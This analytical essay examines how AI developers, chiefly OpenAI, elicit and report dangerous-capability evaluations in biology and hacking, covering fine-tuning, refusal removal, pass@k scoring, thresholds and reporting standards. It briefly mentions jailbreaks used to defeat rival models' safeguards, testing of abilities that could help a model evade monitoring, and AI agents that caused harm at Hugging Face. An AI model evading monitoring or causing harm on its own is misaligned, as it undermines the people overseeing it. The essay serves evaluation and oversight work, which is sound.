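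The results that OpenAI did publish at launch were mixed. ExploitBench tests whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks. In the standard setting, the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol, with its restrictions relaxed for approved users, did better than the specialised model. The gap narrowed when the models had twice as many steps. These results support Adler's case for testing specialised versions, but only in addition to the ordinary model.

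The earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber shows why such comparisons are hard to interpret. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) quotes OpenAI describing an update as "more permissive and more capable". A score for GPT-5.5 with refusals removed but no extra training would separate the effect of removing refusals from the effect of extra training.

### Four recent OpenAI models compared

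The table shows what OpenAI states about four models in these two cards, as of 7 October 2026. On 22 September, OpenAI added two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to the Astra card. The entries for the three GPT-6 models cover the parts of that card on dangerous capabilities.

| Model | Version tested | Refusals removed | Extra training in biology or hacking | Amount of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
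| GPT-6 Astra | One that refuses some questions, plus a helpful-only version | For some Critical biology tests; not stated for hacking | Not mentioned | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Sol | Not specified | Not stated | Not mentioned | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Luna | Not specified | Not stated | Not mentioned | Not stated |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | The specialised product | For sophisticated biology questions, but not malicious requests | Reported for life sciences; denied for virology and biothreat creation | Not stated |

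OpenAI reports extra training for one of the four models, and it did that training to make a product. It doesn't state the amount of extra training for any of the four. The count covers only OpenAI, so it can't show whether Anthropic, Google or the developers of open-weight models now report more than they did in 2025.

OpenAI did not test Luna against the Critical biology threshold because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the High tests. This reasoning assumes that models rank in the same order on both sets of tests, but the Critical rankings are less consistent. GPT-6 Sol did slightly better than Astra on two of the four Critical tests, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol beat every version of both models on another. Luna is probably well below the threshold, but its rank on the easier High tests is weak evidence of how it would respond to training.

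### Why a developer might not do it, or not report it

OpenAI does not explain in either card why it leaves out worst-case training. Several reasons are plausible, some much better than others, and a developer could have more than one.

Cost is the most obvious reason not to fine-tune Astra for biology testing. Training a model of its size costs more than training gpt-oss, and good biology data requires the time of scarce specialists. OpenAI also has some reason to expect a poor return, because its expensive biology training added so little to gpt-oss. But computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle for a company of this size. OpenAI estimates that one portion of its automated search for ways around Astra's safeguards used 200,000 hours on chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100, which would cost $200,000 at an assumed $1 an hour. The company also already has staff and data for training models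 in biology, as Rosalind shows. If OpenAI has concluded from gpt-oss that more training isn't worth the money, it could say so in the system card, and readers could then judge whether a result from 2025 still applies.

The release schedule may be a bigger obstacle to fine-tuning than the cost. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, Sol and Luna on 22 September, and a line of always-on agents called dots a week later. UK AISI, which measured abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring, said that limited testing time had restricted the depth of its analysis. Nobody could fine-tune every model for every danger at that pace. Fine-tuning one model from each generation would be more manageable. A developer could also finish the work after release, at least for a closed model, whose safeguards it can still change. OpenAI revised the Astra card on three dates in its first month, so it could add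 a late result there, but the result would not inform the release decision.

Some developers may also be unwilling to make a model as dangerous as they can. This objection is serious for hacking, because the model could cause harm on its own, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. In OpenAI's laboratory, Astra found new flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack without expert guidance. Astra already had the highest hacking rating, so OpenAI could defend a decision not to train it further.

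The objection is weaker in biology. A model that is better at answering virology questions still needs a person with a laboratory to do harm, so the main danger is that someone steals the model. OpenAI already has to protect its helpful-only versions from theft. For Astra, it encrypts the model's files and monitors every use of the model with tools. A developer could also reduce the risk, with some loss of realism, by training on harmless substitutes. SHP2 is a human protein, and the virus in OpenAI's evolution test infects only bacteria, so a model could practise predictions about them without learning much about human pathogens.

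*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* points out that attackers can train a closed model if someone steals or leaks its weights, or if they get past the checks on a fine-tuning service. A developer that says attackers can't train its closed model is relying on its security, so it should explain in its system card why that security is good enough.

Closed weights are also irrelevant to AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because OpenAI's own staff are the people most likely to train a model for AI research. Astra solved about 78% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, which OpenAI says is below its indicative threshold for High. A version trained for such work might score higher, and OpenAI would have good commercial reasons to build one.

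A developer might fine-tune a model for testing but not report it, because a detailed account could help attackers choose their data or give competitors useful information about training methods. OpenAI already withholds some material for such reasons. It publishes only a summary of its longer internal report on Astra's safeguards, and it shared its detailed biological attack scenarios only with selected outsiders. It could have treated a fine-tuning test the same way.

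A developer can disclose that it ran a test without disclosing the method. It could say that it trained a copy of the model on virology for two weeks and that the score rose by three points, and an attacker would learn almost nothing useful. OpenAI's single sentence about what it left out of Rosalind's training is a good example of this kind of disclosure. FAR.AI's researchers accept that security can justify withholding some details. They propose that developers at least say publicly whether a model has crossed a threshold, and give government bodies the full methods and results. The gpt-oss study contains far more detail than either proposal would require developers to make public, and OpenAI evidently considered it safe to publish.

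The best argument against further testing is that the developer already treats the model as dangerous. Three of Astra's four scores on the High biology tests were above OpenAI's indicative thresholds. OpenAI applied its High safeguards as a precaution, while noting that laboratory studies might later show this to be unnecessary. Testing a fine-tuned version could only have confirmed that decision. If every developer applied safeguards as a precaution, fine-tuning would matter much less.

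A precautionary classification works only for a threshold that the developer assumes the model has crossed. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology but concludes that it is not Critical, and the second conclusion still depends on low scores. The tests for the Critical level are also newer, and their thresholds are less certain. OpenAI calls its thresholds for the four prediction tasks preliminary, and it based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. A threshold set too high and weak elicitation could both lead OpenAI to conclude wrongly that the model is not Critical.

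OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Sol in hacking has the same structure. It treats Sol as High and concludes that it is below Critical, largely because Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol. On flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, Sol built working attacks in at most 5.5% of cases, compared with 31.5% for Astra. That gap is wide, but Sol does sometimes succeed, and reinforcement learning can amplify abilities with a low, non-zero success rate.

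GPT-5.6-Cyber started from a model about as capable as GPT-6 Sol, and OpenAI still judged it below Critical after specialised training. This supports GPT-6 Sol's rating more directly than any score from a model without such training could. But OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to be useful to defenders, so its capabilities may be well short of the worst case. Outsiders would need the promised system card, with the amount and kind of training, to judge how strong this evidence is.

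## Why results from different developers are hard to compare

GPT-6 Astra scored 41% on ProtocolQA, OpenAI's test of debugging laboratory protocols. Qwen3.6-27B, a small model from Alibaba, scored 69.1% on a test of the same name, according to NVIDIA's page for Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model from Meta. These scores don't show that Qwen is better at debugging protocols, because OpenAI changed the original multiple-choice test to require written answers, which are harder to get right, and the Qwen score probably comes from the original version. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* gives 77.5% for GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model older than Astra, which also suggests that the format explains most of the difference.

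ProtocolQA is one of the easier tests to compare because it has a fixed set of questions. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* calls benchmarks the only tests of biological risk that are easy to compare across companies. In the system cards it examined, benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The other tests, such as trials with human participants, differ so much between companies that they often have no common score.

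### Model versions, training and tools

Even a single chart can compare models whose refusals were handled differently. For the Gryphon questions about biological threats, Wallace and colleagues used a version of gpt-oss they had trained not to refuse and a helpful-only version of o3. They had no such versions of the rival open-weight models, so they got around those models' refusals with jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards) and by sampling again. A jailbreak can make a model's answers worse, so the rivals may have been at a disadvantage.

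Which version of a model is tested matters much less when the model rarely refuses. In the hacking tests, OpenAI used the ordinary o3, which refused only 0.7% of the time. But on the Gryphon questions, removing refusals changed gpt-oss's score by 62.5 points, enough to reverse a ranking. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) urged Google DeepMind to publish results for models without safety guardrails, which would make its results easier to compare with OpenAI's and Anthropic's helpful-only results.

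The amount of fine-tuning is harder to adjust for, because extra training improved Qwen3-32B's hacking performance far more than it improved gpt-oss's biology performance. Even if readers know that one company fine-tuned its model and another did not, they can't tell how many points to subtract from the fine-tuned model's score.

Comparisons can also be meaningless when one model was trained on the test questions. The data OpenAI used to fine-tune gpt-oss included the biology and chemistry questions from WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge, and a set of cloning problems from LAB-Bench, a collection of biology tests. Google used both to test Gemini 2.5 Pro (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*), and Anthropic used the cloning problems to test Claude Opus 4. OpenAI didn't report the tuned model's scores on these questions,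 so it made no such comparison itself. But if someone else tested the tuned model on them, comparing its scores with Gemini's would be misleading, because the tuned model was trained on the answers and Gemini, as far as anyone knows, was not.

Tools and scaffolds have produced some of the largest known differences in scores. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* compares results on part of RE-Bench, the set of AI research exercises. Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 in Anthropic's test but had earlier scored 0.51 in METR's. Anthropic's next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 in Anthropic's test, so the gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models.

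Anthropic said its scores were "not directly comparable" with METR's because of "internal infrastructural differences", according to *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*. AI Lab Watch assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was worse. That may be right, but the scores alone don't rule out another difference in the set-up.

Meta tested one of its models on a set of hacking exercises, and it scored 5%. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation and got 100%. AI Lab Watch adds that the model did not have dangerous hacking abilities, so Meta's conclusion was correct even though its test results did not support it.

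### Attempts per task

Developers also give their models different numbers of attempts. The Future of Life Institute records that Anthropic reported pass@30 on its hacking challenges and OpenAI reported pass@12. If a model solves a task in 5% of independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is

$$1-0.95^{12} \approx 46\% \quad\text{in 12 attempts, and}\quad 1-0.95^{30} \approx 79\% \quad\text{in 30.}$$

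The same model would look far more capable under Anthropic's measure than under OpenAI's. If both companies reported 46%, OpenAI's model would succeed in 5% of its attempts and Anthropic's in about 2%.

Using this formula to convert a pass@30 score into a pass@12 score can give a badly wrong result, because it assumes that every task is equally hard for the model and that the model's attempts are independent. The table shows three imaginary models that all succeed in 5% of attempts on average.

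| How the successes are spread | One attempt | 12 attempts | 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance on every task | 5% | 46% | 79% |
| 10% chance on half the tasks, none on the rest | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| Certain success on one task in 20, none on the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Attempts at the same task may also not be independent. A model that misreads a program once may misread it every time, and a fault in the testing software can spoil all 30 attempts. In Wallace and colleagues' formula for repeated attempts, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 would reduce the scores in the top row to about 16% and 24%. But if the model can keep notes between attempts, later attempts may go better than earlier ones.

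Developers could avoid much of this guesswork by publishing the number of runs and successes for each task. Readers could then calculate pass@12 for both companies without assuming that the tasks were equally hard. Publishing these counts has almost no downside when the tasks are public, and developers can identify private tasks by number instead of describing them.

Some scoring differences are larger than a change from 12 attempts to 30. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its one test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72, as AI Lab Watch notes. OpenAI reported some multiple-choice biology questions as consensus@32, which grades the most common of 32 answers. That measure can't be converted into pass@k, because choosing the most common answer can lower a score, while allowing more attempts under pass@k can only raise it.

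Giving a model several attempts at each task can substitute for fine-tuning. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in any of ten tries (pass@10), because it expected that someone could easily improve a model with a 10% success rate. This takes less work than training because the developer only looks for occasional successes that reinforcement learning could amplify. A developer that reports single attempts on a model it hasn't fine-tuned for the test has used neither method, so its score will be lower than that of a competitor that used either one, even if their models are equally capable.

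### Edited tests and missing baselines

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), made by SecureBio, asks about problems in laboratory work. In the system card for o3, OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio recommends a harder version in which the model must pick every correct answer and no others. On that version, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%, an improvement that the easier version did not show. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached its ceiling.

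OpenAI's choice was not unreasonable, since SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 card. But several different sets of scores now share the name VCT. For gpt-oss, which can't read images, OpenAI used the harder format but only the 101 questions that don't need an image, so the gpt-oss scores can't be compared with either of the o3 results.

Human baselines are supposed to make scores easier to interpret, but companies don't supply them consistently. In its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google compared the model's biology and chemistry scores only with those of earlier Gemini models, so readers could see a modest gain over the previous model but not how Gemini compared with human experts. The results looked much more worrying when Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, because Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the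 other three.

The added baselines were imperfect too. The experts had taken the harder version of the virology test and Gemini had taken an easier one, so the comparison made Gemini look better than it should have. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) credits Google with "AI (& human) baselines", which is hard to reconcile with what Reed and colleagues found. The brackets may mean that Google gave human scores for only some of its tests.

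### Thresholds

Two companies could test the same version of a model in the same way, get the same score, and still disagree on whether it was dangerous. In spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 matched or beat experts on three of four biology tests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat them on three of six. OpenAI and Google concluded that their models were below the level of concern, while Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 might be above it. The tests were different, so the companies may all have been right, but AI Lab Watch complains that none of them properly explained how it drew its conclusions from the scores.

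OpenAI has not published a rule for combining the results of its biology tests. Anthropic published thresholds for many individual tests but, according to AI Lab Watch, mostly did not explain what they meant or which ones its decision depended on. Anthropic also wrote that one set of LAB-Bench tests was no longer valid for ruling out danger because Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored too high on it. It later reported that the Claude 4 models scored below the threshold on that set, without mentioning its earlier view.

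How hard a threshold is to reach also depends on how the developer runs the test. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* argues that one of Anthropic's thresholds was too high because Anthropic gave the model only one attempt. A model has to be far better to solve half the tasks on the first try than to solve half of them at least once in ten tries. Two companies with a "50% threshold" may therefore use very different standards.

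### OpenAI's one-sided comparison

Part of OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss was that the model would add little to the risk from existing open-weight models. To measure this, OpenAI compared its fine-tuned model with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It did not fine-tune those three, and on its own tests it did not give them the same tools. Wallace and colleagues say they lacked the capacity to train every rival and so underestimated what the rivals could do at worst.

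The effect on the comparison is easy to write down. Let $g$ be the elicitation gap, in points, that remains after testing. Then

$$\text{true lead} = \text{measured lead} + g_{\text{own}} - g_{\text{rival}}.$$

OpenAI worked hard to bring its own model's measured score close to what a determined user could get from it, but did little of this for rival models, so its measured lead is probably too large. In an invented example, a developer's tuned model scores 66 and an untuned rival scores 63. If a determined user could add 2 points to the first and 8 to the second, the rival would be ahead, 71 to 68.

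This bias makes OpenAI's conclusion stronger. OpenAI found that gpt-oss had only a small lead even though most of the set-up favoured it, so a fair comparison would probably have shown a smaller lead or none. Wallace and colleagues make a similar point about individual results, arguing that a rival that beats gpt-oss despite the disadvantage is probably more capable.

The bias weakens a claim that gpt-oss is ahead. On SecureBio's test of world-class biology, the tuned gpt-oss led DeepSeek R1 with browsing by 4.8 points, a gap that a modest gain from training DeepSeek could have closed. The lead on TroubleshootingBench is more secure, because the original gpt-oss was significantly ahead of the other open models even before any malicious training.

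A less careful developer could make its own model look safe by comparing the model's score as released with a fine-tuned rival's score. Suppose its new model scores 60, and it reports that this is 6 points below the rival's published 66. If a determined user could add 10 points to the new model's score and 2 to the rival's, the new model would score 70 and the rival 68. The developer's comparison would have hidden the risk of releasing the new model.

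The comparison with o3 is also one-sided. OpenAI removed o3's refusals and gave it a browser, but describes no biology training for it. If such training would have raised o3's scores, gpt-oss was further behind than the charts show. But OpenAI also used o3 as a reference point for a model below High, and it had reported no biology fine-tuning when it gave o3 that rating. A tuned o3 might have reached High, in which case a score below o3's would be weaker evidence that gpt-oss was safe.

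Not fine-tuning the rivals also matters apart from the assessment of gpt-oss, because those models are already in circulation and may be more dangerous than anyone has measured. Fine-tuning only the strongest rival would have cost much less than fine-tuning all three, and would have given some idea of the size of any error.

### How much scores change when the training is repeated

Two teams could fine-tune the same model on the same data with the same settings and still get different scores, because training involves chance, for example in the order of the examples. Programmers control this with a number called a random seed, and changing the seed gives a slightly different model.

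Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models from Meta and Mistral, each on two sets of ordinary instructions. They repeated every run with five random seeds and gave the resulting models 440 harmful requests. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests caused by a choice that developers are unlikely to report. Repeated tests of a single trained model also gave different results, because the model chooses its words partly at random.

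A year later, Vishnubhotla and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the earlier study, found that the choice of test and judge can reverse the conclusion. After they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics, it was safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another.

Some of their results were larger still. Qwen-3-8b gave harmful answers to 6.8% of requests before fine-tuning. The rate was 35.8% after training on multiple-choice science questions, but 5.7% after training on science questions with written reasoning. Much of the increase probably came from marking errors, because the multiple-choice training had taught models to answer almost anything with a single letter, and the automatic judge often called these meaningless replies unsafe. A developer that trains a model on multiple-choice biology and then has software mark its long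 answers could have a similar problem.

Both studies mainly measure willingness to answer harmful requests, which fine-tuning disturbs easily. The spread in ability scores is usually smaller, though still large enough to matter here:

- In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation across three seeds was mostly between one and three points. The largest was 6.9, on programming.
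- *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that identical training runs with different seeds varied about twice as much as the ±3.4 points expected from the choice of 1,000 test questions.
- *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports variances on language tests that correspond to standard deviations from about 0.3 points to 4.3, depending on the test.

These are small models, and a long RL run on a frontier model may be more or less stable. Suppose the standard deviation between training runs is two points. If two developers each train one model, their scores would have to differ by about 5.5 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Biology training added at most 4.6 points to gpt-oss's scores. OpenAI's confidence intervals cover only chance variation in testing, and its paper describes a single biology training run, so readers can't tell how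 much of that gain a second run would reproduce.

Training five copies of each model would reduce the 5.5 points to about 2.5, at five times the training cost. Fraser and colleagues accept that this is expensive but think any claim that one model is safer than another requires it. A worst-case test should use the score of the best copy rather than the average, because an attacker can train several copies and keep the best. With a standard deviation of two points, the best of five would score about 2.3 points above the average. The evaluator should choose that copy on a separate set of questions, because otherwise its lead on the test may only reflect luck.

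### The STREAM reporting standard

The easiest remedy is for developers to describe their tests properly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for these descriptions, with 28 criteria drawn up in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and non-profits. On elicitation, a developer should give the exact version of the model, say which safeguards were active, and describe its methods in sufficient detail. Other criteria cover the number of questions, how answers were scored, the number of runs, the human baseline, and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion.

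Reed and colleagues scored the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against this standard. The table gives the best result for any single test in each report, counting criteria that the report met at least partly.

| Report | Criteria met at least partly | Criteria that applied |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 11 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 19 |

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more of the three companies, so the companies could improve a good deal by copying each other. None of them gave full details of elicitation for any test, which readers would need to find out about fine-tuning. Reed and colleagues all helped write STREAM, and the reports they judged came out before it existed. But they had two people score most tests separately, and they sent the results to the companies for comment. They think reports have become more detailed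 over time, so newer ones might do better.

STREAM would let readers see why two scores differ, but it wouldn't make the scores comparable. McCaslin and colleagues say it measures the quality of reporting, not of the tests, and the first version covers only benchmarks in biology and chemistry. Its checklist also doesn't list fine-tuning separately, so a developer could describe its prompts at length without saying whether it had fine-tuned the model. Adding a yes-or-no question about domain-specific training would fix this.

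Following the standard would mainly require staff time, when staff are already rushing to finish before a release. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template to reduce the work. Some of the missing details, such as the number of questions, can be copied from the paper that introduced the benchmark.

### Stated budgets and score-against-effort curves

For fine-tuning, the most useful addition would be a stated training budget covering the number of examples, the amount of computing, staff time, and the number of runs tried. Readers could then consider which attackers could match the developer's effort. *Audit Cards* (2025) makes a related proposal for documenting the context of an audit. Wei and colleagues stated a budget for their $36 experiment. Wallace and colleagues gave the assumed attacker's budget but not the cost of their own training, and they published a chart of the score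 rising during training without giving the number of steps.

A developer can easily publish its budget, although this may give competitors a hint about its methods. But the budget doesn't show the quality of the data, which mattered a lot in the password experiments. Two developers that each spent $1 million could have used very different examples.

A curve of the score against effort is more informative than a single point, because it shows whether more effort would still have helped. The best examples so far concern computing at test time. AISI found that about 8% of its hacking tasks were solved only when the model could use at least 10 million tokens, and some needed up to 50 million. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. A developer that stopped at 1 million would have missed these gains. In *Evidence for inference scaling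 in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular conclude that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do.

Extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running an attack to see if it succeeds, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. On a medical test, every model levelled off within the standard budget. Newer models also gained more from extra computing than older ones, so a small budget can hide part of the difference between two generations.

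Developers could plot the same kind of curve for training. Separate runs on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the data would together use a little under twice the computing of the full run. Saving copies of the model during a single run would require only extra testing, but it shows the effect of longer training more than the effect of more data. If one company's curve is flat and another's is still rising, the second company's score is more likely to be an underestimate, although poor data can also flatten a curve.

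If a developer wants to keep its scaffold private, *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* suggests also running the same model with the best public scaffold and comparing the results. A developer could do the same for training by fine-tuning the model once on a public set of examples and once on its own examples, then publishing both scores. The public run would give outsiders a common reference point, and the difference between the scores would show how much the private data had added.

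### One evaluator for every model

An outside evaluator that tested every company's models the same way would remove most of these differences. AISI comes close to this for hacking. It gives each model the same tasks and the same 2.5-million-token budget, so it can compare models from different companies and track progress over time.

A uniform procedure can also understate what models can do. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that AISI keeps its token limit so that it can compare models, while acknowledging that the limit holds them back. Without it, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate the length of task a model can handle. Even with the limit, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, so its estimates for them have very wide error bars. In separate tests on simulated networks, AISI gave Mythos Preview 100 million tokens,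 and the model was still improving when it reached that limit.

The procedure that gives the fairest comparison between models may not give the best estimate of the worst case. An evaluator could publish two scores for each model, one from the standard procedure, to be used only for ranking models, and one from its best effort to elicit dangerous capabilities, to be used only for deciding whether the model is dangerous.

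"The same procedure" is also harder to define once training is involved. Training on a given number of examples costs more for a large model than for a small one, so an evaluator who spends the same amount on each will train the large model on fewer examples. A set of examples may suit one model's style better than another's. The evaluator would have to choose a procedure, and companies whose models did badly could dispute that choice.

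Access is the harder problem, because the evaluator would need weights, or permission to fine-tune, from every company. It would also need secure computers and people who know virology. Competitors can't easily take on this job, because a company testing a rival's model through ordinary access would face all of the model's safeguards. In Meta's table of biology scores, the column for Claude Opus 4.6 is blank.

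More outside testing doesn't by itself make developers' results comparable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it works with a wide range of outside testers. If those testers use different methods, or don't also test Anthropic's and Google's models, readers will learn more about OpenAI's models but still won't be able to compare them with other developers' models.

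### Confidential reporting

Some details that readers need could also help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave such details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* proposes that reporting to approved government bodies be compulsory and that companies agree on what counts as a model without safeguards.

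This would remove developers' best excuse for saying nothing about fine-tuning. It could also make results comparable, but only if one body received every company's reports and had the staff to analyse them. If each developer chose its own reviewer, the reviewers would give separate private opinions without a common standard.

The public would have to trust the reviewer, who might depend on the developer's goodwill for future access. The terms of that access can also limit what the public learns. For example, METR deleted a passage from its gpt-oss review at OpenAI's request. A useful agreement would let the reviewer state, without the developer's approval, which version the developer tested, whether it fine-tuned the model in the dangerous field, and whether its effort matched that of the attacker it claimed to be worried about.
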